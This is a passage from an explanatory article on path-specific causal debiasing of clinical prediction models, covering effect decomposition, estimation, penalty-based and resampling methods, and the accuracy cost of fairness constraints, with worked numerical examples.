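# Debiasing a clinical classifier along a causal pathway: effects on errors and overall accuracy

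## Causal pathways in a clinical classifier

A clinical classifier is a computer model that uses data about a patient to predict something about their health, such as the probability of a heart attack. Its predictions can depend on the patient's sex or race, which fairness researchers call protected attributes, in several ways at once. For example, sex may be an input to the model, affect the symptoms that doctors record, or correlate with how often people see a doctor. Path-specific debiasing means training or altering the model so that some of these influences no longer affect its predictions while others remain. The method comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of changing something. The goal is to remove the effects of prejudice and unequal care while keeping the real differences between patients that a good diagnosis depends on.

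### Scores, thresholds and errors

Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, describe a fairly typical classifier. Every five minutes, it uses an intensive care patient's monitor readings, laboratory values, medications, age and sex to score the risk that the patient's circulation will fail within twelve hours. If the score passes a threshold, the system issues a warning; otherwise, the staff see nothing. Developers fit such a model to data from past patients, using each patient's recorded outcome, which may be wrong, as the label.

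The threshold turns a graded score into a yes or a no, and each threshold produces a different mix of errors. For example, among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will have a heart attack, a model might flag 80 of those 100 and 180 of the 900 who will stay well.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the disease whom the model flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
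| Missed-diagnosis rate | Share of patients with the disease whom the model labels healthy | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of patients without the disease whom the model flags | 180 of 900, or 20% |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients whom the model labels correctly | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |

A lower threshold would catch more of the 100 heart attacks but raise more false alarms among the 900 patients without one. Accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare. A model that flags nobody would miss every heart attack here and still be 90% accurate, ten points better than the useful model.

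Two other measures, AUROC and calibration, don't depend on a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with the disease have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5. Calibration is the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.3 have the disease. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every score of a well-calibrated model makes the scores too low but doesn't change the AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order.

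### The standard fairness model

Heart attack is a good case to follow through. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, used the records of a large urban medical center to predict which patients with ischaemic heart disease, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle, would go on to have a heart attack. They chose sex as the protected attribute because women's symptoms often differ from the ones doctors regard as typical, so that doctors diagnose women late or miss them. (The records hold only "male" or "female", with no indication of how staff obtained the entry.)

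To separate the ways in which sex can matter, they used a template called the standard fairness model, which comes from Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. It sorts all the variables into four groups:

- **X**, the protected attribute. Here it is sex, with x₀ for female and x₁ for male.
- **Z**, the confounders: variables that go together with X and with the outcome, but that X does not cause. Kashyap and colleagues put race here, and also use of health services, which they counted as the number of days per year with a visit, diagnosis or procedure.
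- **W**, the mediators: variables that X may influence and that may influence the outcome in turn. Here W is the patient's clinical history, which a larger model had compressed into 768 numbers.
- **Y**, the outcome: whether the record shows a heart attack.

Arrows run from X to W and Y, from W to Y, and from Z to W and Y. An arrow means only that one group can influence another. The substantive assumptions are that there is no direct influence where an arrow is missing and, above all, that no hidden common causes link the groups. The template is usable on health records because it doesn't require working out how the hundreds of variables inside W affect one another.

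Sex can be associated with the outcome through three pathways. The direct pathway runs straight from X to Y. A doctor who thinks of heart attacks as a male disease may send a man for tests and reassure a woman with the same complaints, and a model with sex among its inputs can reproduce this pattern in its scores. But Kashyap and colleagues cite a randomized experiment on lupus, an autoimmune disease, in which clinicians were less likely to diagnose men than women with the same symptoms. The indirect pathway runs through W. Women's symptoms differ from men's, so their records differ too, and the diagnosis is based on the record. The spurious pathway runs through Z and involves no effect of sex. If women and men in the data happen to differ in how often they use health services, and frequent visitors have more chances to receive a diagnosis, sex and diagnosis will be correlated.

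That last placement is debatable. Kashyap and colleagues treat visits as a stand-in for social circumstances, such as access to care and trust in it. But if being a woman itself changes how readily a person seeks or receives care, the number of visits is a consequence of sex, so it belongs in W and its influence counts as indirect. The arrow from W to Y is also debatable. It suits a recorded diagnosis, because symptoms lead a doctor to make one, but it should be reversed for the disease itself, because the heart attack causes the chest pain. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this the anticausal direction and analyse it separately.

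### The three effects

Each effect is a difference between two probabilities, some of which belong to situations that never occur. Write Y(x₁) for the outcome a patient would have as a man, whatever the patient's actual sex, and W(x₀) for the record the same patient would have as a woman. Then Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the outcome for someone who counts as male on the direct pathway but whose record is the one that person would have as a woman. No one proposes to carry out such an intervention, as Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge. The notation is there to pull apart influences that always arrive together in the data. With P for the probability that the outcome occurs, the definitions are:

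- **Direct effect** = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀))) − P(Y(x₀)). Sex changes from female to male and the record stays as it would be for a woman.
- **Indirect effect** = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀))) − P(Y(x₁)). Sex stays male on the direct pathway and the record changes from a man's to a woman's.
- **Spurious effect at x** = P(Y | x) − P(Y(x)). This compares the patients who really are of sex x with the whole population set to x, so that only the confounders differ.

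The order of subtraction in the spurious effect follows Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*; their 2022 work has it the other way round. In either version the effects add up exactly to the gap that anyone can observe in the data:

P(Y | x₁) − P(Y | x₀) = direct − indirect + spurious at x₁ − spurious at x₀

The indirect effect takes a minus sign because it runs from male to female, the opposite direction from the other effects. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of men and 5% of women have a heart attack on record, a gap of five points. Setting everyone to male would give 9.5%, setting everyone to female 5.5%, and setting everyone to male with a woman's record 6.5%. The direct effect is then 6.5 − 5.5 = 1 point, and the indirect effect is 6.5 − 9.5 = −3 points. The spurious effect is +0.5 points for men and −0.5 for women. Together, these effects account for the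 full gap, since 1 − (−3) + 0.5 − (−0.5) = 5.

The gap alone cannot show this split, however large the dataset. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, where the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. In one simplified model, gender has no direct influence on admission. Men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, where the admission rate is 70 points higher, and this produces the whole gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In another model, the department makes no difference and the university favours men by 14 points. A court would judge the two universities very differently, even though the gap is the same.

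In the recorded diagnoses of heart attack, Kashyap and colleagues estimated a direct effect of 0.003, with a confidence interval that includes zero, an indirect effect of 0.008, and a spurious effect of −0.001. (Their indirect effects for heart attack have the opposite sign to the formula above, so a positive value means that a typically male record raises the chance of a diagnosis.) In the predictions of the baseline model, which was trained without any fairness intervention, they found a direct effect of 0.073 and an indirect effect of 0.153. They conclude that the model introduced a direct bias against women that the data did not contain.

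Part of that increase may come from the threshold. The model's effects were calculated from its yes-or-no predictions, at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate). When a disease is uncommon, such a threshold usually flags many more patients than will fall ill, as in the earlier example with 260 flags for 100 heart attacks, and two large percentages have more room to differ than two small ones. The near-zero direct effect in the data also doesn't prove that doctors ignored sex, because the effect is an average and opposite influences can cancel. In a hiring example from Plečko and Bareinboim, the employer is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman, so the average direct effect is zero.

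### When a pathway is unfair

A pathway is not necessarily unfair. Sex can change the true risk of a disease, and a model that ignored the difference would misjudge patients of both sexes. Kashyap and colleagues cite figures showing that only 4% to 22% of people with a lupus diagnosis are men. Some of that imbalance is presumably biological, and some comes from doctors who overlook lupus in men. Hoche and colleagues argue that a difference in model performance should be corrected unless it has a biological or clinical cause, in which case it should be documented and the model used with care. Similarly, the business necessity provision in US employment law can permit an employer to use a criterion that correlates with race or sex if it is relevant to the job.

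The direct effect, which Kashyap and colleagues read as a sign of direct discrimination, can also reflect physiology. It includes every influence of sex that does not pass through the variables in W, and no record is complete. If hormone levels affect the risk of a heart attack and the record lacks them, their influence will appear as a direct effect. The indirect pathway can likewise carry both a difference in physiology and the effect of doctors failing to order a test for women. For this reason, Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, mark individual arrows as fair or unfair, so that an analyst can correct one mediator for the influence of sex and leave another as it is.

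Using sex as an input can even help the patients whom debiasing is meant to protect. Pfohl and colleagues define presentation shift as the case in which a disease is equally common in two groups but looks different in each. Group membership then adds information beyond the symptoms, so a model that includes it should predict better. Suppose fatigue precedes a heart attack more often in women than in men. A model that uses sex can give a tired woman a higher score than a tired man. Once the developers close the direct pathway, both get the same score.

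### Other definitions of fairness

The simplest remedy is to leave sex and race out of the inputs. This mostly fails because a model can recover them from other variables, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. When Kashyap and colleagues withheld sex and race from the heart attack model, the AUROC barely changed (0.814 against 0.812) and the indirect effect fell only from 0.153 to 0.149. They still estimated a direct effect of 0.058. A model that never receives sex has no direct effect by definition, so that figure probably reflects the estimation method, which used a reduced set of the 768 features.

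Leaving a protected attribute such as race out of a model can also make it unfair. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) imagine a place where people of one race prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. Aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red. A car insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges people of that race, and a linear model that includes both race and colour corrects the error.

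Another approach is to compare error rates. Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as independence between the prediction and the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no classifier, this means that sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in both groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity, so a woman with a heart attack is as likely to be flagged as a man with one. Both criteria have clear appeal in medicine, and a perfect classifier would always satisfy them.

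Because real classifiers are imperfect, the criterion conflicts with estimating each patient's risk correctly. Suppose that typical symptoms mean a 50% risk of heart attack and atypical symptoms a 10% risk, for women and men alike, and that a model assigns exactly these risks and flags only the patients with typical symptoms. Among 1,000 men, 200 have typical symptoms. The model catches 100 heart attacks and misses 80 among the other men, a missed-diagnosis rate of 44%. Among 1,000 women, only 100 have typical symptoms. The model catches 50 heart attacks and misses 90, a rate of 64%. It misses a larger share of women's heart attacks even though it is perfectly calibrated for both sexes and sex has no direct effect on its output.

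Pfohl and colleagues examined six ways in which groups can differ and worked out which fairness criteria the best possible model is guaranteed to meet in each. Equal error rates are guaranteed in only one of the six, where the groups differ only in how common the disease is and the model does not use group membership. A gap in missed diagnoses is therefore weak evidence of an unfair pathway, and blocking an unfair pathway may not eliminate the gap. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their test, which uses only the outcome, the prediction and the group. Different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution of these three variables.

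Kusner and colleagues set a much stricter causal standard. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for any given patient, the distribution of its predictions would be the same had the patient's sex been different, with everything that sex influences changed to match. The simplest way to meet this standard is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute does not cause. This closes both the direct and indirect pathways, but a spurious association can remain because the model can still use confounders. Kashyap and colleagues reject the rule as infeasible for health records because most clinical variables could be consequences of sex or race, which leaves very few predictors. Under this rule, their heart attack model would keep race and the number of visits but lose its 768 clinical features.

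Path-specific fairness lies between these positions. Chiappa and Gillam call a decision fair to an individual if it matches the one the same person would have received had their sex been different along the unfair pathways but unchanged along the fair ones. Plečko and Bareinboim give a version for whole populations. The best predictor under their definition has the lowest possible error subject to two conditions: the effects the analyst has chosen to remove are zero, and the remaining effects are as large as they are in the data. The baseline heart attack model shows why the second condition is needed. Its indirect effect was 0.153, compared with 0.008 in the records, so even an analyst who considered the whole indirect pathway legitimate would have to reject the model.

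### The question in testable form

The question of whether debiasing "works" must be made more specific before it can be tested. For the heart attack model, a testable version might ask whether removing the direct effect of sex lowers the missed-diagnosis rate among women whose ischaemic heart disease a panel of cardiologists has confirmed, without reducing the AUROC over all patients by more than 0.01.

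Which error is worse depends on the disease. Hoche and colleagues note that false alarms are easier to accept than missed cases when a condition is serious and needs immediate treatment. But any model will miss fewer women with the disease if it flags more women, so a comparison of models with and without debiasing has to hold the false positive rate or the total number of flags constant. Otherwise, the effect of a changed threshold can be mistaken for an effect of debiasing.

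Whose errors change matters just as much. The gap between women and men can close because women's errors fall or because men's rise, and nobody is better off if men's errors simply rise. Hoche and colleagues distinguish two aims a developer might have. An egalitarian aim is to minimize the difference between the best- and worst-served groups, while a maximin aim is to do the most for the worst-served group, whatever happens to the difference. An intervention can achieve one aim without achieving the other.

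The label can also introduce bias. The intensive care model of Hoche and colleagues had no true record of circulatory failure to learn from, so its developers used a proxy that combined high blood lactate with low arterial pressure. This proxy can be wrong for neurological patients, who receive drugs that keep their blood pressure up. Heart attack records have a similar weakness if doctors miss heart attacks in women, because a model that correctly flags a missed case is then counted as making a false positive.

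The last item is the loss of overall performance that the hospital will accept. Drug trials call such a limit the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would still not be meaningful. A margin of 0.01 in AUROC allows the debiased model to rank one more in every hundred pairs of patients in the wrong order. Whether that is tolerable is a clinical judgment, and those making it should do so before they see the results.

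## How a pathway is measured and removed

Developers remove a pathway in five steps: they draw the causal graph, estimate each effect in the records and in a baseline model's predictions, choose which pathways to close, train or alter a model to close them, and measure the effects again on new patients. Kashyap and colleagues followed roughly this order for heart attack and three other diseases. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so an error in the graph or the estimates can produce a model that appears fair but is not.

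### Drawing the graph

The standard fairness model supplies most of the causal graph, so the analyst only has to sort variables into groups. Kashyap and colleagues chose the protected attribute from disparities already described in the medical literature, using sex for heart attack and lupus, and race for type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia. If each row of data is a hospital stay, illnesses known at admission should be grouped with the confounders.

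Another option is causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers the arrows from patterns of dependence in the data. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) checked how much the choice of graph matters. They used the records of 299 heart failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. One medical expert, consulting the published literature, drew a graph with 27 links. Four discovery algorithms each found 6 to 10 of those links and added 1 to 4 that the expert had not drawn.

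The researchers then estimated the effects of sex under the expert's graph and under the graph from one algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference). Switching from the expert's graph to FCI's changed the direct effect from −6.88% to +3.17% and the indirect effect from −4.48% to +5.03%. These sign changes mean little because the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39%. The contribution of ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, fell from 3.59% to 2.41%.

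The reclassification of variables matters more. Under the FCI graph, every covariate except ejection fraction moved from the indirect pathway to the spurious one. A developer who wanted to remove the indirect effect would therefore act on many variables under the expert's graph but only on ejection fraction under the FCI graph. Small samples probably push discovery algorithms in this direction, since an algorithm that misses a weak link from sex to a laboratory value has no basis for classifying that value as a mediator. The expert's graph isn't a secure standard either, because it rests on one person's judgment and contains loops, which the usual methods for estimating effects don't allow. The audit can't establish which graph is right, although it shows that the choice affects the answer.

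### Estimating the effects

The direct and indirect effects both contain P(Y(x₁, W(x₀))), the probability of a heart attack for people who count as male but have the records they would have as women. No such people exist, so the analyst has to build them from real patients. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, give the standard formula, which holds if the graph is right:

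P(Y(x₁, W(x₀))) = Σ P(Y | x₁, w, z) × P(w | x₀, z) × P(z), summed over all values of w and z

The analyst averages men's risk for each kind of record, weighting each kind by how common it is among women. For example, suppose the confounders have no effect and the record holds a single item, whether the patient's chest pain is typical. The pain is typical in 60% of men and 30% of women. Among men, 12% of those with typical pain and 4% of the others have a heart attack. If men had women's records, their heart attack rate would be 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4%, compared with their real rate of 8.8%. If the rate for women is 5.1%, the direct effect is 6.4 − 5.1 = 1.3 points and the indirect effect is 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4 points.

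Weighting gives the same answer without a model of risk. The analyst counts each man with typical pain as 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 men and each other man as 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 men, which gives the weighted group the same mix of symptoms as the women. Among 1,000 men, the 72 heart attacks with typical pain count as 36 and the 16 others count as 28. The total is 64 in 1,000, or 6.4%.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. It starts with the risk model's estimate and adds the weighted average of that model's errors. Suppose the risk model gives men with typical pain a risk of 8%, which is 4 points too low. The first method then yields 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2%. These patients make up 60% of the men and each has a weight of 0.5, so the correction adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 points and restores the 6.4%. If instead the risk model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average out to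 zero for each kind of record, so the wrong weights add no bias. The estimate is correct, apart from chance, as long as one of the two models is correct.

### Too many mediators

This protection weakens as the record grows. If the record holds ten independent items like the one above, the weights multiply, and a man with the atypical value on all ten counts as 1.75¹⁰, or about 269, men. Only about one man in 10,000 has all ten, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes one. The weighted sample carries about as much information as an unweighted sample 1/24 its size. With twenty items, the fraction is less than 1/500.

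The underlying problem is that a long record reveals the patient's sex, so hardly any men have records that could be mistaken for a woman's. The risk model is also less accurate because it has to be fitted to hundreds of inputs at once, and double robustness does not guarantee a correct estimate when both models are wrong.

Kashyap and colleagues measured the errors on artificial patients, using a small neural network to simulate each arrow of the standard fairness model so that they knew the true effects. They report large errors with about 500 or more mediators, although their detailed figures start at 750. They then tried several ways of shrinking the record: keeping the features that differ most between the groups, compressing the whole record, or keeping the features that best predict the outcome.

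The last approach worked best overall. One version of it, permutation feature importance, shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much worse the predictions become. The table gives the average error of the estimated effects, as a percentage of the true effect, with 100,000 simulated patients.

| Mediators | Direct effect, all features | Direct effect, top 20% | Indirect effect, all features | Indirect effect, top 20% |
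|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 32% | 11% | 53% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 4% | 33% | 18% |
| 1,250 | 10% | 32% | 30% | 93% |
| 1,500 | 9% | 10% | 31% | 14% |
| 1,750 | 26% | 7% | 51% | 12% |

Errors were larger with fewer patients. With 750 mediators and 10,000 patients, the average errors were 79% for the direct effect and 124% for the indirect effect, and selecting features reduced them only to 46% and 78%. The error for the spurious effect, which doesn't involve the mediators, was about 12% with 10,000 patients and 1% with 100,000.

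The errors don't rise steadily with the number of mediators, probably because each row comes from a different simulated world with different true effects. The row for 1,250 mediators is the most worrying because keeping the top 20% of features tripled both errors. The true effects are unknown for real patients, so nobody can tell whether selection has helped or hurt. The heart attack model has 768 mediators, so it is closest to the first row. Even in that row, errors after selection ranged up to 32% for the direct effect and 49% for the indirect effect across simulations.

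This approach doesn't work for medical images, because each pixel is a variable. In *SPARC*, Tian, He and colleagues (2024) avoid the estimate by training a network to alter the image until a second network, given the diagnosis, can no longer predict the patient's sex or race from it. They prove that the direct effect is zero if the image contains no information about sex or race beyond what the diagnosis implies. However, their direct pathway differs from the one in the standard fairness model. It runs through the image and includes all information about sex or race that the diagnosis doesn't account for, much of which Kashyap and colleagues would count as indirect.

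### Penalizing the effects

After estimating the effects, developers choose which pathways to remove. Kashyap and colleagues compared the size of each effect in the data with its size in the baseline model, and compared both with what clinicians know about bias in the disease. For heart attack, they chose to remove the direct and indirect effects. For lupus, they chose to remove only the direct effect, partly because doctors tend to overlook the disease in men. This choice can't be derived mathematically, and Nabi and colleagues want policymakers, lawyers, bioethicists or the public to have a say in it.

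One way to close the chosen pathways is to make the model pay for them during training. Plečko and Bareinboim search for the model f that minimizes

average loss of f + λ × [(DE(f) − t₁)² + (IE(f) − t₂)² + (SE₀(f) − t₃)² + (SE₁(f) − t₄)²]

Here DE(f) and IE(f) are the direct and indirect effects in the model's predictions, and SE₀(f) and SE₁(f) are the spurious effects for women and men. Each target t is zero for a pathway the developers want to remove and equals the effect in the data for a pathway they want to keep. This Lagrangian form replaces strict conditions on the effects with a penalty, weighted by λ, for missing the targets.

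Suppose the developers want to remove only the direct effect from the baseline heart attack model. The direct effect is 0.073, and its target is 0. The indirect effect is 0.153, and its target is 0.008, the value found in the records. If we ignore the small spurious effects, the bracket is 0.073² + 0.145² ≈ 0.026. At λ = 1, the penalty is much smaller than a typical loss (a model that gives every patient a 50% risk has a log loss of 0.69). At λ = 100, the penalty is 2.6, and training will mostly consist of reducing it.

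The right λ is therefore the smallest one that does the job, and Plečko and Bareinboim find it by repeated halving:

1. Start with a range for λ, from zero to some large number.
2. Train a neural network with λ at the middle of the range.
3. Estimate its effects on separate evaluation data, and test whether each one differs from its target.
4. If any test finds a difference, the penalty is too weak, so continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue with the lower half.
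5. Stop when the range is narrow enough.

Starting from a range of 0 to 100, ten rounds of training narrow λ down to within 0.1.

Step 4 is the weak point because it treats a failure to detect a violation as proof that there is none. Suppose a model's only fault is a direct effect of 0.073, and it flags about a quarter of patients. With 200 women and 200 men in the evaluation data, the standard error of a simple difference between their flag rates is about 0.043. The test would detect a violation only if the observed difference were about 0.085 or more, so this model would pass about 60% of the time. The search would then move on to weaker penalties and never return to the stronger ones. With 20,000 patients of each sex, the standard error is about 0.004, and the same model would almost certainly fail. Plečko and Bareinboim correctly expect their method to improve as the data grow, but this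 helps little when the disease is rare or the minority group is small.

A safer rule would accept a model only if the whole confidence interval for each effect lay within a margin fixed in advance, such as 0.01 on either side of the target. With a small evaluation set, the intervals would be too wide for any model to pass.

Kashyap and colleagues used the penalty but not this search. They tried values of λ between 0.1 and 100 and kept the model with the best balance between loss and average effect on validation data. They also trained models that penalized only one effect. In schizophrenia, the direct effect rose from 0.120 to 0.177 when they penalized only the indirect effect. This is a good reason to give every pathway a target, as the full formula does.

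### Predicting from a fair world

In *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), Nabi and Shpitser instead look for a "fair world", a probability distribution that is as close as possible to the real one but in which the unwanted effect is zero or within a narrow range. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In practice, the analyst fits a statistical model to the data in the usual way but allows only solutions whose estimated effect lies within the range.

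New patients are difficult to handle because their records come from the real world. If doctors order fewer heart tests for women, a woman's record already reflects that bias, and no one knows how many tests she would have had in the fair world. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over the values she might have had there, weighted by their probability. Nabi and colleagues also allow the developer to draw the values at random, which is why Kashyap and colleagues call their version causally fair resampling.

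Either way, the prediction ignores this woman's own recorded value for every variable that the analyst averages or redraws, which can make it less accurate. Chiappa and Gillam used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and treated as unfair both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Averaging cut accuracy from 82% to 72%, below the roughly 74% that a model that learned nothing useful would have scored. Nabi and Shpitser regard some loss of accuracy as unavoidable, because making the best use of all the information is what makes the prediction discriminatory.

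*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) partly solves this problem by rewriting the statistical model so that the unwanted effect is one of its parameters, which the analyst can set to zero. The method also fits the model to past and new patients together and treats the new patients' outcomes as missing data, so it doesn't need to average. However, a hospital where patients arrive one at a time would have to refit the model for each of them.

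It isn't clear how much Kashyap and colleagues averaged over in the heart attack study. They write that they averaged over sex and the mediators. If they had averaged over the whole clinical record, the model could have used only race and the number of visits to predict, and the indirect effect would have been zero. But the resampled model kept an indirect effect of 0.107 and almost all of the baseline's AUROC, so its predictions must still have used much of each patient's own record. The model's good accuracy is therefore little evidence of how the original method would perform on health records.

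### Correcting the mediators

Chiappa and Gillam keep the patient's record and correct it. Suppose doctors order three heart tests for a typical woman and five for a typical man in the same condition, and the analyst considers the difference unfair. A woman who had four tests had one more than the typical woman. That extra test presumably reflects something about her health, so the method keeps it and changes only the typical number, from three to five, which gives her a corrected count of six.

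The method then carries the correction along the graph. If more tests lead to more recorded diagnoses, it recalculates her diagnoses as if she had had six tests. It does not change any mediator that depends on sex only through arrows the analyst considers fair. Finally, it predicts her outcome from the corrected record, with her sex set to male if the direct pathway is also unfair.

When all the relationships are linear, the procedure is equivalent to adding the same number to every woman's score. The order of patients within each sex doesn't change, so a hospital could make the same yes-or-no decisions with the original model by using a lower threshold for women.

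Real relationships are rarely linear, so Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to infer a hidden variable for each mediator that represents everything about the patient apart from sex and the other known causes. If the model can't fully capture the true effect of sex, the part it misses ends up in the hidden variable and remains in the "corrected" record. They therefore add a second penalty that pushes the hidden variables to have the same distribution in women and men.

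In the census data, the second penalty nearly removed the difference between the sexes in the hidden variable for marital status, but it also lowered accuracy. Before the penalty took effect, the difference was 611 on the paper's scale and the corrected predictions were 81.7% accurate. After 3,000 further training steps, the difference was down to 7 and accuracy to 80.2%. After 12,000 more steps, accuracy had fallen to 74.0%, the level of a model that has learned nothing. The result depends on when training stops, and the method gives no rule for stopping. The 80.2% is higher than the 72% from averaging, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. The averaging method held the estimated unfair effect within a fixed range, whereas the accuracy figures for the correction are reported without an estimate of that effect.

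The correction also requires a believable equation for every mediator on an unfair pathway. Writing one is feasible for marital status or the number of tests, but much harder for the 768 numbers that summarize a clinical history in the heart attack model, which have no individual meaning.

### Deleting inputs

Deleting features is much simpler than any of these methods. Leaving out sex removes only the direct pathway, so Kashyap and colleagues also ranked the features by how much their averages differ between the groups, and kept only the 300 to 700 that differ least. A second version, greedy selection, weighs this difference against how much the feature helps prediction.

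The methods treat the woman with four heart tests differently. Deletion discards the number of tests for everyone, including the part that reflects her health. Averaging replaces her four tests with the number a woman like her might have had in the fair world. Correction changes the four to six. The penalty keeps the four but changes how much weight the model gives them. In theory, deletion wastes the most information. It also ignores why a feature differs between women and men. The difference can come from biology, biased care or a confounder, and the ranking treats all three alike.

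Greedy selection nevertheless worked well in some cases, such as schizophrenia, where it removed the estimated direct effect of race with almost no loss of AUROC. Kashyap and colleagues suggest that health records contain redundant information, so a model can recover the relevant facts about a patient's health from other features.

### Measuring again

The last step is to estimate the effects in the new model's predictions, using patients who played no part in training. The result is only as good as the estimator, and models that never receive sex or race provide a test of it. Their true direct effect is zero by definition. Kashyap and colleagues trained such models for all four diseases and obtained these estimates:

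| Disease | Protected attribute | Direct effect, baseline model | Direct effect, model without sex and race | 95% interval for the model without sex and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Sex | 0.073 | 0.058 | 0.017 to 0.062 |
| Lupus | Sex | −0.038 | −0.089 | −0.094 to −0.077 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Race | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.041 to 0.078 |
| Schizophrenia | Race | 0.120 | 0.014 | −0.004 to 0.030 |

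In three of the four diseases, the interval excludes the correct value, probably because the estimator used only the selected features while the models also used the others. Suppose the estimator uses chest pain, and the model uses both chest pain and blood pressure. Men and women with the same chest pain still differ in blood pressure, so the model gives them different scores. Because the estimator does not include blood pressure, it attributes the difference to sex itself.

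The exception, schizophrenia, supports this explanation. The models for the first three diseases use clinical histories compressed into 768 numbers, and information about sex or race is probably spread across many of them. The schizophrenia model uses separate counts of diagnoses, tests and prescriptions, and earlier experiments had shown that the top 30% of these features predict as well as the full set. That left less influence to be mistaken for a direct effect, and the estimate is close to zero. This support is limited because the schizophrenia study also used a different database, kind of model and feature selection method, and Kashyap and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

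The baseline heart attack model's estimated direct effect is 0.073, close to the upper end of its confidence interval of 0.032 to 0.077. An interval from resampled patients would normally lie more evenly around the estimate, and the imbalance suggests that 0.073 is on the high side.

If a model takes sex as an input, the developer can test its use of sex directly by switching that entry, leaving the rest of the record unchanged, and averaging the change in output over women's records, with weights for the confounders. This test doesn't require choosing mediators. It would show how much of the 0.073 comes from the model's use of sex. That share may be small, since the estimate is still 0.058 for a model that can't use sex.

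The same flaw can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Deleting the features that differ most between women and men also removes much of what the estimator wrongly counts as a direct effect. The estimated direct effect can then fall to zero even if the model uses the entry for sex exactly as before.

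## What removing a pathway costs in accuracy

Path-specific debiasing stops a model from using some of the information in its data, so in theory it can lower the best possible model's accuracy but not raise it. The size of the loss depends on how strong the removed effect was and how the developers removed it. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy has to fall, largely because they study different constraints.

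### The basic argument

The models that satisfy a fairness constraint are a subset of all the models the developers could have trained, so the lowest loss among them can't be below the lowest loss overall.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) worked out how fairness constraints change the best decision rule for algorithms that advise judges on whom to detain before trial. They gave each detention a cost c, measured in violent crimes prevented, and proved that the best unconstrained rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race. Constraints such as equal detention rates generally require a different threshold for each racial group.

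The same reasoning applies to heart attacks. Suppose a hospital accepts up to five flags for each heart attack it catches, so c is 0.2. To flag more women without raising the total number of flags, it lowers the threshold for women to 0.1 and raises the threshold for men to 0.3. It now flags women with risks between 0.1 and 0.2 in place of men with risks between 0.2 and 0.3. If the average risks in these two bands are 0.15 and 0.25, the hospital catches one fewer heart attack for every ten swaps.

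The argument has several premises, and real studies rarely meet all of them:

- Training finds the best model available. Neural network training doesn't guarantee this, and a constraint may happen to steer it towards a better solution.
- The data are unlimited. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, point out that only someone with infinite data could compute the best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy. Any model fitted to a finite sample falls short of its target, and the shortfall can be uneven, with one group's error rising while the other's falls. A constrained model can therefore beat an unconstrained one fitted to the same patients.
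- The test patients come from the same population as the training patients. A link between sex and diagnosis that helps at one hospital may mislead at another.
- The labels are correct. Otherwise the argument applies only to accuracy as measured against the records.
- Both models have the same inputs, and the test uses the loss that training minimized. A model with the lowest log loss in its class need not have the highest AUROC.

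*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites work that improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in existing data. Each of these approaches changes one of the argument's premises, so the results don't refute it.

### A worked example

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Let X be a patient's sex, with 0 for women, 1 for men and equal numbers of each. W is a laboratory value, and Y is a score for the severity of a disease:

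W = X + noise

Y = X + W + noise

The two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are no confounders. Being male raises severity by 1 point directly and by 1 point through W, so men score 2 points higher on average. The table compares five linear models, each with its intercept refitted so that its average prediction matches average severity. The group difference is men's average prediction minus women's.

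| Model | Prediction | Mean squared error | Group difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | X + W | 1 | 2 |
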